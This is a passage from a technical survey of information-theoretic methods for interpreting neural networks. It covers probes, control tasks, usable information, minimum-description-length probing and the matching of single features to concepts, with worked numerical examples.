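Random labels are an imperfect test of this. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) introduced a probe that gets labels by prompting a language model, and it reached 74.48% accuracy on a control task. Its selectivity would have ranked lowest among the probes compared, but other evidence in the paper pointed the opposite way. The paper attributes the conflict to the assumption that activations can't encode random labels. That assumption is doubtful because each word always gets the same random label, and the activations usually identify the word.

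Control tasks remain in use, and Barez and colleagues treat high selectivity as evidence that a layer encodes a property. Some researchers now design the controls around a particular shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) describes probes that predict which activations from a model's written-out reasoning will recover the right answer when copied into another run. Activations from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could do well by detecting position alone. One control gives all activations at a position the same random label. Another shuffles the real labels among activations at the same position, so position can't be used to tell them apart. All 50 probes in the main results scored higher than this second control, by an average of about 0.28 for the language model Llama 3.1 8B and about 0.26 for Qwen 2.5 7B.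 Each score is the probability that a probe ranks a random success above a random failure, so guessing would give 0.5.

### Control functions and gain

Pimentel and colleagues agree that a probe's result needs a baseline, but they alter the activations instead of the labels. A *control function* c takes the activations and discards part of what they carry. The *gain* is the information lost:

Gain = I(Z;R) − I(Z;c(R)) = H(Z|c(R)) − H(Z|R)

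Their control functions keep only the identity of the word. For example, BERT's activations for "love" differ from sentence to sentence, but a control function replaces them all with one fixed list of numbers. The gain is then the information that comes from context. To estimate it, they trained one set of probes on the activations and another on the fixed lists, then took the difference between the two losses.

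They used the multilingual version of BERT and eleven languages: Basque, Czech, English, Finnish, Indonesian, Korean, Marathi, Tamil, Telugu, Turkish and Urdu. One control used fastText, a method that learns a fixed list of numbers for each word from a large body of text. The other used one-hot codes, which give each word its own arbitrary slot. These are the results for parts of speech in three of the languages, in bits:

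| Language | H(Z) | Loss with BERT | Loss with fastText | Loss with one-hot codes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| English | 3.61 | 0.23 | 0.39 | 0.64 |
| Korean | 3.04 | 0.33 | 0.60 | 1.15 |
| Turkish | 3.03 | 0.36 | 0.23 | 0.88 |

BERT beat fastText in only five of the eleven languages, and never by more than 9% of H(Z). Pimentel and colleagues conclude that most words are barely ambiguous in their part of speech, so predicting it is a poor test of whether a network handles context. They also tried dependency labels, which give a word's grammatical relation to another word, such as subject or object. BERT beat fastText on these in every language, but by at most 12% (in English), and by less than 5% in five languages.

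BERT is a small, old model, and these figures are not evidence about current ones, but they do show how the estimates can go wrong. In Turkish, the estimated gain over fastText is −0.13 bits, although a true gain can't be negative, because discarding part of the activations can't add information. The estimate is the difference between two losses, each too high by an unknown amount, so it is neither an upper nor a lower bound on the true gain.

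One-hot codes identify each word exactly, and fastText vectors depend only on the word, so the codes must carry at least as much information as the vectors. Yet in Turkish, the probe was left with 0.88 bits of uncertainty when it used one-hot codes and 0.23 bits when it used fastText. This is probably because fastText gives similar vectors to similar words, so a probe can label words that weren't in its training data. The 0.65-bit difference measures how much more easily the probe learns from fastText vectors than from one-hot codes.

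Zhu and Rudzicz argue that selectivity and gain are nearly equivalent, because their errors have almost the same form when both use cross-entropy. Their derivation assumes that control labels are independent of the activations, an assumption that *Probing via Prompting* calls into question. Their experiments add little support. Across more than 10,000 probe settings, the rank correlation between the two measures was 0.16 in English, 0.14 in Spanish and 0.09 in French, where 1 is perfect agreement. They call this agreement high because the accuracy and cross-entropy versions of the same measure correlated no better, but that mostly suggests that all of these criteria rank probes differently.

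### The same information in every layer

The one-hot codes are a small case of a much larger problem with mutual information. Let X be the input, such as a sentence, and let R be activations that the network computes from it without any randomness. Anyone who has the sentence gains nothing from also having the activations, so H(Z|X,R) = H(Z|X). Anyone who has only the activations can't become more uncertain, on average, by also getting the sentence, so H(Z|X,R) ≤ H(Z|R). Together these give H(Z|X) ≤ H(Z|R), and subtracting both from H(Z) gives:

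I(Z;R) ≤ I(Z;X)

This is a case of the *data-processing inequality*, by which no calculation on a signal can increase the information it carries about something else. If the mapping is also one-to-one, so that different sentences always produce different activations, the sentence is a function of the activations. The inequality then holds in the other direction too, so the two quantities are equal.

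In a one-to-one network, every layer carries exactly as much information about every concept as the raw input does. This is true even if the network's weights are random and untrained. If the network isn't one-to-one, later layers can only lose information, so the pixels of a photograph always carry at least as much information about a concept as any layer that depends on them alone. Researchers therefore can't use raw mutual information to determine which layer represents horses, or whether training gave the network a representation of horses at all.

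Pimentel and colleagues assumed that BERT gives every word in every sentence unique activations, and considered this a mild assumption. *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves a version of it for the usual design of large language models, in which each token's activations depend only on that token and earlier ones. For any two different prompts, the weights that produce identical final-layer activations at the last token form a set of zero volume in the space of all possible weights. Random initial weights fall in that set with probability zero, and the probability is still zero after any finite number of training steps.

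The proof treats activations as exact real numbers and requires smooth activation functions, so Nikolaou and colleagues also checked real models. They compared the last-token activations of 100,000 prompts (about 5 billion pairs) in six language models and found no identical pairs. They then wrote an algorithm that recovers a prompt one token at a time, given one layer's activations at every position. It reconstructed all 100 test prompts from GPT-2 Small exactly, in about 28 seconds each. They write that when a probe fails on such a model, "it is not because the information is missing".

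This result applies to whole layers. A single neuron or sparse autoencoder unit discards most of the input, so different units can carry different amounts of information about a concept, and the horse feature's 0.266 bits remain meaningful. The theorem also doesn't cover image models, which Nikolaou and colleagues leave as an open problem.

Gain has the same problem. With perfect probes, the gain over word identity would equal the information that the rest of the sentence adds to the word. This quantity depends on the language, such as English or Turkish, and is the same for every network that preserves the sentence. Pimentel and colleagues draw this conclusion themselves and recommend that researchers study how easily a probe can extract information. Measures of usable information are attempts to define this ease precisely.

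### Information beyond the sensors

Another response is to subtract whatever the input already carries. Marstaller, Hintze and Adami (2012), in *The evolution of representation in simple cognitive networks*, define representation as the information that internal states carry about the environment beyond what is in the sensors at the time. With Z for the environment, R for the internal states and X for the sensors, the amount is:

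I(Z;R|X) = H(Z|X) − H(Z|X,R)

They wanted to exclude cases like a digital camera, whose memory matches the scene in great detail only because it stores what came through the lens.

Marstaller and colleagues tested the measure on simulated agents that had to catch small falling blocks and avoid large ones. Each agent had four sensors with a blind spot in the middle, and the blocks fell diagonally, so the agent often had to remember earlier sensor readings to tell a block's size or direction. They evolved networks of logic gates and more conventional neural networks for 10,000 generations, with 200 runs of each. In both kinds, the measure rose on average as the agents improved. At the end of evolution, the logic-gate networks that performed better also tended to score higher on the measure (a correlation of 0.55), but there was no significant correlation among the neural networks. The measure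 can also be applied to a single node, for instance to give the number of bits it carries about whether the block is to the left or right.

An image classifier's activations, by contrast, depend only on the photograph, so adding them to the photograph leaves the uncertainty about horses unchanged. H(Z|X,R) equals H(Z|X), and the difference is zero for every feature, layer and concept. The definition thus groups a trained classifier with the camera, although training has shaped the classifier's processing and the camera learns nothing. Marstaller and colleagues mention learning and goals when they explain why the camera doesn't count, but neither appears in the formula.

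A language model also scores zero if the sensors include its whole prompt and it runs without randomness. If a researcher counted only the current token as the sensor, the measure would pick up what the activations retain from earlier tokens, which might be a reasonable measure of memory. But the model receives the whole prompt as input, so the researcher has to choose what counts as the sensor, whereas the agents' sensors register only the present moment.

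### Errors in the estimates

Probes work best for concepts with a short list of labels. When researchers compare features with something continuous or high-dimensional, such as another layer or an image, they need more general estimators. One common type, the *variational* estimator, uses a model trained to distinguish true pairs of values from mismatched ones. The model's performance gives a lower bound on the mutual information.

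The sample size limits how much mutual information these bounds can certify. Foresti, Franzese and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Diverse and Comprehensive Benchmarks for Mutual Information Estimation*, illustrate this with a number drawn uniformly from 0 to 1 and a second variable that records which of n equal intervals it falls in. The mutual information is log₂ n bits, but fewer than n samples can't cover every interval. More generally, a reliable lower bound that makes no assumptions about the distribution can grow only with the logarithm of the sample size, so certifying 20 bits takes on the order of a million samples. This limit matters a great deal for the mutual information between two layers, but hardly at all for "horse", which has at most 1 bit to find, or for parts of speech, which have fewer than 4.

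Foresti and colleagues compared variational estimators with two other types: those that use the distances between neighbouring data points, and those that use a generative model of the data. In low dimensions, the neighbour-based methods were fast and the most accurate, but they were too slow for raw images. The generative methods worked best with high dimensions and large amounts of information, but needed the most data. All three types did worse after the researchers applied a complicated one-to-one transformation to the data, even though this doesn't change the true mutual information. Layers of a language model are related in much the same way, so estimates for two layers can differ even when the layers contain the same information.

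Overfitting causes errors in the other direction. Abdelaleem and colleagues tracked two variational estimators on data with a true value of 4 bits. On the training data, the estimates could rise above the true value with no sign of when they passed it. On held-out data, they rose and then collapsed. The researchers therefore stop training where the held-out estimate peaks, then repeat the calculation on halves, thirds and smaller fractions of the data. If the estimate changes linearly with the number of parts, they extrapolate to unlimited data; otherwise, they report a failure. A similar check is possible for a probe. If its bound is still rising as the training set grows, the layer probably holds more information than the current estimate.

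Mutual information between high-dimensional variables can sometimes be estimated accurately from few samples. Abdelaleem and colleagues generated pairs of 500-number lists whose dependence came from only 10 underlying variables, and recovered the 4 bits of mutual information from 256 samples. When the dependence was spread over 500 underlying variables, even about 100,000 samples gave an estimate far too low. A concept that depends on a few directions in a layer should therefore be much easier to measure than one spread over thousands, but researchers rarely know in advance which kind they are measuring.

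They also tried pairing noisy images of the same class from CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. When the estimator started from the pixels, its estimate was still rising at around 100,000 samples. When they first passed the images through a pretrained image classifier, the estimate quickly settled at about 3 bits. The classifier had put the information about the class into a form that the estimator could find with far fewer examples, though it can't have added any to what was already in the images.

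## Measures that count only extractable information

Mutual information measures how much information a representation carries, regardless of how easily it can be extracted. *Conditional probing* (Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues, 2021) illustrates this with a code that gives every sentence its own arbitrary integer. The integer identifies the sentence, so it carries as much information about the grammar as BERT's activations do. But someone who has only the integer needs a table of every sentence to tell whether the subject is plural, whereas a simple probe can learn to read a good deal of grammar from BERT's activations.

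Shannon's measure treats the two alike because it assumes a decoder with unlimited computing power and full knowledge of the probabilities. Several other measures assume a more limited decoder. Some restrict the kind of decoder, and others also account for how many labelled examples it needs.

### Usable information

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, replace the unlimited reader with a family V of decoders, such as all linear probes. A decoder f in V takes activations r and outputs a probability f[r](z) for each label z. The remaining uncertainty is the lowest average surprise that any decoder in the family can achieve:

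H_V(Z|R) = minimum over f in V of the average of log₂(1/f[r](z))

(Strictly, it is the limit that the decoders can approach, since there may be no single best one.) H_V(Z) is the same quantity when the decoder sees no activations and has to output the same probabilities every time. *V-information*, or usable information, is the difference:

I_V(R→Z) = H_V(Z) − H_V(Z|R)

The family V must allow a decoder to ignore its input, which a linear probe can do by setting its weights to zero. This ensures that V-information is never negative. If V contains every possible function, V-information equals mutual information.

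For an ordinary probe, label entropy minus loss is still a lower bound on mutual information. If the probe is linear, the same difference also estimates the linear V-information, and a larger probe would estimate a different quantity. Xu and colleagues prove that the error in such an estimate typically shrinks in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of examples, as long as the family of probes isn't too complex.

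Unlike mutual information, V-information can increase from one layer to the next. Suppose a neuron outputs −1, 0 or 1 with probabilities 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4, and the photograph shows a horse exactly when the output is 0. The label has 1 bit of entropy and the neuron determines it, so the mutual information is 1 bit. A linear decoder can make the predicted probability of a horse rise with the neuron's output, fall with it or stay constant, but it can't make the probability peak at 0. It does best by predicting 50% every time, so the linear V-information is zero.

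Now suppose the next layer squares the number. Horses now give 0 and everything else gives 1, so a linear decoder can separate them with arbitrarily high confidence. The linear V-information is now 1 bit, even though squaring only discarded information (the sign). The data-processing inequality holds for an unlimited reader, which could do the squaring itself, but fails here because linear decoders can't square their input. Xu and colleagues give the example of an encrypted message, which, until someone decrypts it, reveals almost nothing to a reader who can't break the code.

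V-information is also asymmetric, because one variable can be easier to predict from another than the reverse. This asymmetry may not explain why a feature represents horses and not the reverse, since it may run in the opposite direction. Xu and colleagues note that effects are usually easier to predict from causes than causes from effects. Horses cause the feature's activity, so by that rule they would carry more usable information about the feature than the feature carries about them.

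*Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) calls V-information "observer-relative" and describes a version for single inputs, which can be negative. It is Scarantino's measure for the true label, with a decoder's probabilities in place of the actual probabilities. When the horse feature fires on a photograph without a horse, the decoder's probability for "no horse" drops from 0.9 to 1/3, so the feature provides log₂((1/3)/0.9), or about −1.43 bits. The negative value means that the feature made a decoder trained to find horses less confident in the correct label, whether or not the feature represents horses.

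### What a layer adds to a baseline

Researchers often measure what a layer contributes by subtracting a baseline probe's score from the score of a probe on the layer, as Pimentel and colleagues did to measure gain. Hewitt and colleagues point out that this difference can be negative even when the layer holds exactly the information the baseline lacks. Suppose a layer encodes a word's part of speech only when the word is ambiguous, like "love", which can be a noun or a verb. Most words are not ambiguous, so a probe on this layer would score lower than a baseline probe given only the word.

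*Conditional probing* gives the baseline B to both probes. One probe also receives the layer's activations, while the other receives zeros in their place. The difference between their losses estimates the usable information that the layer adds:

I_V(R→Z|B) = H_V(Z|B) − H_V(Z|B,R)

Hewitt and colleagues applied conditional probing to ELMo with linear probes, using its bottom layer, which ignores context, as the baseline. For parts of speech, subtraction gave 0.20 bits for the first contextual layer and 0.16 for the second, while conditional probing gave 0.22 and 0.20. About half of the apparent drop came from information already in the bottom layer, which supports Hewitt and Liang's suspicion that word identity had distorted the comparison. The effect was clearer in RoBERTa, a 2019 language model with twelve contextual layers. Under subtraction, information about parts of speech seemed to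 fade in the later layers, but conditional probing showed that the information missing from the bottom layer persisted much deeper into the network. For named entities and sentiment, conditioning did not change the pattern.

A baseline alone can still mislead when the inputs change. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, adds a ceiling, the best score that the full input allows, and reports how far a probe gets from the baseline (the floor) towards it:

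(probe's score − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

Garg trained small networks to combine the results of several studies, then tested them on studies with noisier results. The conditional gain for one quantity, measured as a share of variance, fell from 0.58 to 0.31 because the noisier inputs contained less information about that quantity. The largest possible gain also fell, from 0.62 to 0.33. The network still captured about 95% of the possible gain, so the drop does not show that it had stopped representing the quantity.

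Garg also rechecked published results on language models against floors computed from the text alone, including the finding that Llama 2, released in 2023, represents where places are. Short letter sequences in the names of places around the world predicted their coordinates with an R² of 0.61 (where 1 is perfect prediction). A language model was therefore unnecessary for much of the raw score. The published probes still closed 63–77% of the gap between the floor and a perfect score for places worldwide and in the United States. Within New York City, the floor was 0.33, and the probes scored 0.22 for the smaller model and 0.36 for the larger one, so neither clearly improved on the text.

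The text explained even more of the probes' accuracy in another result. Probes read a user's age, gender, education and socio-economic status from the activations of Llama 2's chat version with 94–98% accuracy, but a classifier that saw only short word sequences from the conversations scored 92–98%. The conversations were role-plays written to reveal these attributes, so, as Garg says, we can't tell from the probes' accuracy whether the model represents them.

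*Structured but Silent* (2026) reduces this problem by testing probes on deceptively worded queries. The probes use the activations of Llama 3.1 8B to predict which capabilities a query requires. On 220 such queries, they got the targeted requirement right 79% of the time, compared with about 62% for two text-only classifiers. This is good evidence that the activations offer more than surface cues. However, subtracting the classifiers' accuracy from the probes' accuracy may underestimate what the activations would add to the text.

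### The cost of sending the labels

V-information depends on the best decoder in a family, regardless of how many examples are needed to find it. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) proposes a measure that also reflects how many examples are needed. In its setup, Alice has a network's activations and the correct labels, while Bob has only the activations. Alice must send Bob the labels in as few bits as possible. The method takes activations, labels and a type of probe, and returns a number of bits. Fewer bits mean the labels are easier to extract.

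In their *online code*, Alice sends the first block of labels using log₂ K bits per label, where K is the number of classes. Alice and Bob then each train the same probe on that block from the same random seed, so their probes are identical. Alice uses her probe to encode the next block. A label to which the probe assigns probability p takes log₂(1/p) bits. They retrain on all the labels sent so far and repeat the process until Bob has every label.

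Suppose the task is to label 16 photographs as "horse" or "no horse", using activations from either of two layers. The percentages below are the probabilities that the probe gives to each correct label:

| Photographs | Layer A | Bits | Layer B | Bits |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1–2 | no probe yet | 2.00 | no probe yet | 2.00 |
| 3–4 | 80% | 0.64 | 50% | 2.00 |
| 5–8 | 90% | 0.61 | 60% | 2.95 |
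| 9–16 | 95% | 0.59 | 80% | 2.58 |
| Total | | 3.84 | | 9.52 |

Without activations, encoding the labels would take 16 bits. If both probes give every correct label a probability of 95% after training on all 16 photographs, their final losses are identical, at about 1.2 bits in total, so the loss alone would not distinguish the layers. The code lengths would still differ, because layer B's probe needed more examples to reach 95%.

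Voita and Titov interpret the rest of the code (about 2.7 bits for layer A and 8.3 for layer B) as the bits needed to describe the probe. *Does Compression Imply Generalization?* (2026) supports this reading by proving that the excess is an upper bound on a form of description length for the trained network's parameters. Voita and Titov also tried a *variational code*, which encodes the probe's weights directly and uses fewer bits for weights that don't need to be precise. Its results were similar to those of the online code. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) notes that earlier work on other tasks found the online code much tighter.

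The main result concerned the control task, in which every word has a random label. A probe on ELMo's bottom layer was 93.7% accurate on real parts of speech and 96.3% accurate on the random labels, so the layer seemed to encode the random labels better. The online code took 173 kilobits for the real labels and 302 for the random ones, because the probe needed far more examples to learn the random ones. Accuracy ranked the two tasks wrongly for eight of ten probe designs, while code length ranked them correctly for all ten. Code length also separated trained networks from untrained ones. On another set of part-of-speech data, the first contextual layer gave 97.8% accuracy with trained weights and 95.7% with random weights, but the codes took 192 and 294 kilobits.

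In *Gender Encoding Patterns in Pretrained Language Model Representations*, Zakizadeh and Pilehvar (2025) used the online code to study how BERT, RoBERTa and similar models encode the gender of the person in a biography. In every model, gender was easiest to extract at the final layer. Shortly before the final layer, it was harder to extract than from the same network with random weights. Methods for removing bias from a model's output sometimes made gender easier to extract from its activations.

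Code length also has a weakness: it depends on the size of the dataset. Whitney, Song and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating representations by the complexity of learning low-loss predictors*, show that this can reverse the ranking of two representations. In their example, the inputs are d binary digits, and the label records whether a certain subset of the digits contains an odd number of ones. One representation is a copy of the label that is sometimes wrong, and the other is the raw digits. The faulty copy gives the shorter code when there are few examples. Once there are many more than d examples, a learner can work out the exact rule from the raw digits, which then give the shorter code. Whitney and colleagues propose setting a target loss in advance and counting only the loss above it, so that the result no longer depends on the size of the dataset.

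In *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026) apply a similar idea to data. They define *epiplexity* as the structure that an observer with limited computing power can learn from a dataset, as opposed to the part that looks random to that observer. They estimate it roughly as the area between a model's loss curve during training and its final loss, which closely resembles the number of bits Voita and Titov count for describing the probe. Epiplexity measures how much there is to learn in total and doesn't single out any one concept.

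### An agent with limited data

Pimentel and Cotterell (2021), in *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing*, measure what an agent can extract after seeing a particular set of examples, d. The agent starts with prior beliefs and updates them on d. It then predicts new labels, with and without the activations. *Bayesian mutual information* is the difference in its average surprise:

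I_θ(R→Z|d) = H_θ(Z|d) − H_θ(Z|R,d)

In both terms, the predictions come from the agent's beliefs but are scored using the true frequencies, so new information can make the predictions worse. In an example adapted from Pimentel and Cotterell, two fair coins are independent, but the agent believes that they match two thirds of the time. The agent's average surprise at the second coin is 1 bit before seeing the first and 1.085 bits after, so the first coin provides −0.085 bits. If the agent's beliefs were true, it would provide 0.082 bits.

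Pimentel and Cotterell plotted this quantity for parts of speech and grammatical relations in English, Basque, Marathi and Turkish, training probes on 50 dataset sizes, from one example to the whole collection. For grammatical relations in English, the activations of BERT and similar models provided negative information when examples were scarce, because the probes overfitted. The simpler fastText vectors provided positive information from the same amount of data. For parts of speech, random word vectors provided far less information than fastText at first, but the gap slowly narrowed as the data grew, as the theory predicts when both kinds of vector identify the word.

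With unlimited data, Bayesian mutual information converges to ordinary mutual information if the agent's possible beliefs include the truth, and to V-information if they don't. The useful result is therefore the whole curve, which shows how quickly the information becomes available as data increases. Pimentel and Cotterell consider it arbitrary to restrict probes to linear ones, and prefer to limit the agent's knowledge of the task. But they still had to choose the probes, which had up to two layers, and a prior over the weights. A different prior could change the early part of the curve, where models differ most.

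### Which decoders to allow

These measures all change a researcher's claim from "the network represents horses" to "decoders of this kind can read horses from the network". Baker and colleagues compare this to an encrypted file, which arguably represents its contents only for people who have the key. Allowing every decoder would avoid having to choose a kind, but it would bring back Shannon's problem. A similar problem arises when researchers match a network's states to a causal model and allow any mapping between them. For claims about the network, the relevant decoder is presumably the rest of the network, but nobody knows how to specify exactly which functions it can compute, so researchers usually substitute linear decoders.

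One reason to use linear probes is that they are easy to train, easy to compare across layers and hard to mistake for a network that solves the task on its own, as *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026) notes. Another is that a neuron in the next layer typically starts by taking a weighted sum of its inputs, so a linear decoder reads roughly what a single neuron could read. In a language model, the step that turns the final activations into scores for the next token is also close to linear. The *logit lens* applies that step to earlier layers and often produces sensible predictions. *Why Linear Interpretability Works* (2026) tries to explain such successes through the networks' architecture.

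The choice between linear and nonlinear probes sometimes makes little difference to the conclusions. *How Do LLMs and VLMs Understand Viewpoint Rotation Without Vision?* (2026) describes probes for direction and orientation in language models and vision-language models. The nonlinear probes were more accurate, but both kinds led to the same conclusions about which model did better and how accuracy changed across the layers.

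A linear decoder may miss information that the network can use, because most layers are followed by many nonlinear steps. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) cites work in which a nonlinear probe recovered sentence structure more accurately than comparable linear probes in several languages. A linear decoder may also count information that the network can't use, since it can read any direction in a layer, including one that the next layer's weights filter out.

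A linear probe can also fail because the researcher has labelled the concept unhelpfully. Othello-GPT is a small network trained to predict legal moves in the board game Othello, where players flip each other's discs. Garg reports that a linear probe for whether each square was black, white or empty was 74% accurate, below the 80% Garg obtained from knowing only who had placed each disc, without simulating any flips. When researchers kept the same network and family of decoders but relabelled the squares as "mine", "theirs" or "empty", relative to the player to move, a linear probe reached 99%, well above the new baseline of 81%. Baker and colleagues point out that a decoding experiment tests an assumption about the content and an assumption about the format together, so a failure doesn't show which is wrong.

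Another argument for linear decoders is that researchers often *steer* models, changing their behaviour by adding a vector to their activations. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) defines a *probe gap*, the accuracy of a nonlinear readout minus that of the logit lens. According to the paper, steering is unlikely to work where the gap is large, even though the information is present. If so, linear decoders would identify the information that researchers can most easily control.

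*Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) found exceptions among 72 cases, covering 12 tasks on each of six language models. The logit lens could decode the relevant information in 61 cases, and a version adjusted for each layer could decode it in one more. Another five cases required a nonlinear probe, and no decoder worked in the last five. Steering still worked in all ten cases where both versions of the lens failed. Linear decoders were a good guide in most cases, but their failure did not show that a model lacked the information or could not use it.

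## Matching single features to concepts

A probe trained on a whole layer can show that the layer carries information about horses, but not which units carry it. To label a single neuron, direction or sparse autoencoder unit, researchers compare its activity with a list of candidate concepts and keep the one that fits best.

### The matching procedure

Researchers run labelled inputs through the network and record the unit's activation on each one. They choose a threshold above which the unit counts as firing, or sort the activations into several bins. For each concept, they fill in a table of counts like the one for the horse feature and calculate a score, then rank the concepts by score. They recalculate the top scores on new inputs, because choosing the highest of many scores favours concepts that scored well partly by chance.

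The threshold can change the ranking. *MAxBench* (2026), which tests methods for recovering concepts from activations, tries nine thresholds for every sparse autoencoder unit and keeps the best result. Trying nine thresholds instead of one makes a good result more likely to occur by chance, so the check on new inputs matters more. *ESSI* (2026), a method for finding the units that match a concept in images, holds out 20% of the concept's images. It keeps all patches from an image on the same side of the split, since they may be too alike to count as new.

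A single threshold works poorly for some neurons because their activations can be strongly negative as well as strongly positive. In the language model that Tigges and colleagues studied, neurons affect later layers most when their activations are above the 97th percentile or below the 3rd. A table for such a neuron needs at least three columns, for low, middle and high activations. Fereidouni, Haider and colleagues (2026) instead compare the distributions of a neuron's activations across concepts.

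*ConceptTracer* (Knauer, Beinrucker and Rodner, 2026) applied the procedure to TabPFN, a network that makes predictions from tables of data. The inputs were emergency department visits, and the concepts were 660 diagnosis codes, from broad groups such as diseases of the circulatory system to particular conditions such as heart failure. TabPFN has 24 layers of 192 neurons each, which gives about three million neuron-concept pairs. To find out how high a score could get by chance, the researchers repeatedly shuffled the diagnoses among the visits and recalculated the scores. Fewer than 1% of the neurons matched particular concepts better than chance.

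A match also had to be selective to count. Knauer and colleagues define *selectivity* as a neuron's score for one concept divided by the sum of its scores for every concept on the list. (Hewitt and Liang's selectivity is a different measure.) A neuron's selectivity therefore depends on which concepts are on the list. If the photographs contain no donkeys or zebras, adding "equine animal" to a list that already has "horse" halves the selectivity of a neuron that responds only to horses.

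### How the score changes the match

Suppose a feature fires on 200 of 10,000 photographs: all 100 that show zebras, 60 that show tigers and 40 that show horses. The candidate concepts are "zebra", "stripes" and "animal". *Precision* is the share of the photographs the feature fires on that show the concept, *recall* is the share of the photographs showing the concept that the feature fires on, and F1 is 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall).

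| | Zebra | Stripes | Animal |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Photographs with the concept | 100 | 400 | 3,000 |
| Of these, feature fires on | 100 | 160 | 200 |
| Mutual information, bits | 0.061 | 0.065 | 0.035 |
| Share of the concept's entropy | 75% | 27% | 4% |
| Precision | 50% | 80% | 100% |
| Recall | 100% | 40% | 7% |
| F1 | 67% | 53% | 13% |

"Stripes" scores highest on mutual information by a small margin, "animal" scores highest on precision, and "zebra" scores highest on every other measure. Recall favours narrow concepts, while precision favours broad ones, because a feature that fires only on zebras also fires only on animals.

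Raw mutual information is biased against rare concepts. If a concept is present in 1 of every 1,000 inputs, its entropy is:

H(Z) = 0.001 × log₂(1000) + 0.999 × log₂(1/0.999) = 0.0100 + 0.0014 = 0.0114 bits

A perfect feature for this concept therefore scores 0.0114 bits. If another concept is present in half of the inputs, a feature that fires on 60% of the inputs with that concept and 40% of those without it is little better than a coin toss, but it scores 1 − 0.971 = 0.029 bits, more than twice as much as the perfect feature.

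Dividing by the concept's entropy corrects this, giving 100% for the perfect feature and 3% for the poor one. The correction matters only when researchers compare different concepts. For a single concept, it divides every feature's score by the same number, so the ranking doesn't change.

Normalised scores for rare concepts, however, are unreliable because they are based on few examples. The sparse autoencoder in *Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* has 65,536 units and keeps the 256 most active ones for each token. If a concept occurs at only one token in the data, up to 256 units have perfect recall for it, whatever else they respond to. Knauer and colleagues sensibly dropped every diagnosis with fewer than 100 cases, so their results don't cover neurons for rare conditions.

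F1 ignores the inputs on which the concept is absent and the feature is silent, so it can give a high score to an uninformative feature. If 90% of photographs show animals, a feature that fires on every photograph has an F1 of 95% for "animal" but carries zero bits of information about whether a photograph shows one. The Matthews correlation coefficient, which *MAxBench* uses, is the ordinary correlation between two yes-or-no variables and uses all four cells of the table. Unlike mutual information, it is negative when a feature is less likely to fire on inputs with the concept than on inputs without it.

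The best match can also depend on whether the search starts from a feature or a concept. "Stripes" may be the best concept for the feature in the table, while a different feature that fires on flags, shirts and zebras is the best one for "stripes". *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) treats both concepts and units as sets of data points and shows that the two directions of matching can disagree. One concept can overlap with many units and one unit with many concepts, so a dictionary that gives each unit a single concept leaves out some of these overlaps.

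### Correlated concepts and missing candidates

A feature can score well for a concept that it doesn't respond to. Suppose that 80 of the 100 horses in a thousand photographs stand on grass, and that 100 of the other 900 photographs also show grass. A perfect grass detector then provides 0.155 bits of information about whether a photograph shows a horse, which is a third of the total uncertainty. The detector scores much higher for "grass", but if "grass" isn't among the candidate concepts, the detector may be labeled "horse".

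Räz (2022), in *Emergence of Concepts in DNNs?*, applies the philosopher Bas van Fraassen's "bad lot" argument to a method that matches a neuron's most active image regions against a fixed set of labelled objects. According to the argument, the best explanation on a list may still be false, because the true one may not be on the list. Looking at the regions directly doesn't fully solve the problem, since a region that contains an aeroplane also contains a tube with wings, and the neuron could be responding to either. *Position* (2025) argues for using sparse autoencoders to discover concepts that researchers don't yet know to look for. This adds concepts to the list, but someone still has to describe what each new unit responds to.

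Better-chosen inputs can separate concepts that usually occur together. After statistical matching, *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations* (2026) tests features on pairs of images that differ in exactly one concept. The grass detector would fail this test for "horse", because removing the horse from the field wouldn't change its activation. For some concepts, no such pair exists. In the hospital data, two of the best matches for predicting transfers to intensive care were "mental and behavioural disorders" and "depressive episode", and every patient with the second diagnosis also belongs to the first group.

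A good score also doesn't rule out that the feature responds to something else entirely. Take a neuron that fires on every cat face and every car front, and suppose that each appears in 5% of photographs, never together. The neuron removes 65% of the uncertainty about cats, more than the 57% that the horse feature removes about horses, and it does equally well for cars. Researchers who tested only "cat" would see a feature with perfect recall and many apparent errors. (Whether such firings really are errors is a separate problem.)

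### Concepts spread over several units

One concept may also be divided among many units. Suppose ten units each fire on a different ten of the 100 horses, perhaps by breed, and on nothing else. Each unit alone carries 0.034 bits about horses, or 7% of the total, so none of them looks like a horse feature. These amounts add up to 0.339 bits, but the units together carry all 0.469. The sum is too low because a horse can be ruled out only when all ten units are silent. If we know only that one unit is silent, the photograph may still show a horse of another breed.

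The sum can also be too high. Two exact copies of the original horse feature carry 0.266 bits each but only 0.266 bits together, an overlap called *redundancy*. *Synergy* is information that only the combination provides. In the purest case of synergy, a concept is present exactly when one of two features fires and the other doesn't. If all four combinations of firing and not firing are equally common, each feature alone carries zero bits about the concept and the pair carries 1 bit.

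*Partial information decomposition* splits the information in a pair of features into four parts:

I(Z;F₁) = unique₁ + redundant

I(Z;F₂) = unique₂ + redundant

I(Z;F₁,F₂) = unique₁ + unique₂ + redundant + synergistic

Subtracting the first two quantities from the third gives synergy minus redundancy, so the tables of counts determine only this difference. A difference of zero could mean that the features have neither synergy nor redundancy, or equal amounts of both. Telling these cases apart requires a further definition of redundancy, and there is no generally accepted one. Knauer and colleagues suggest this decomposition as a next step for their tool.

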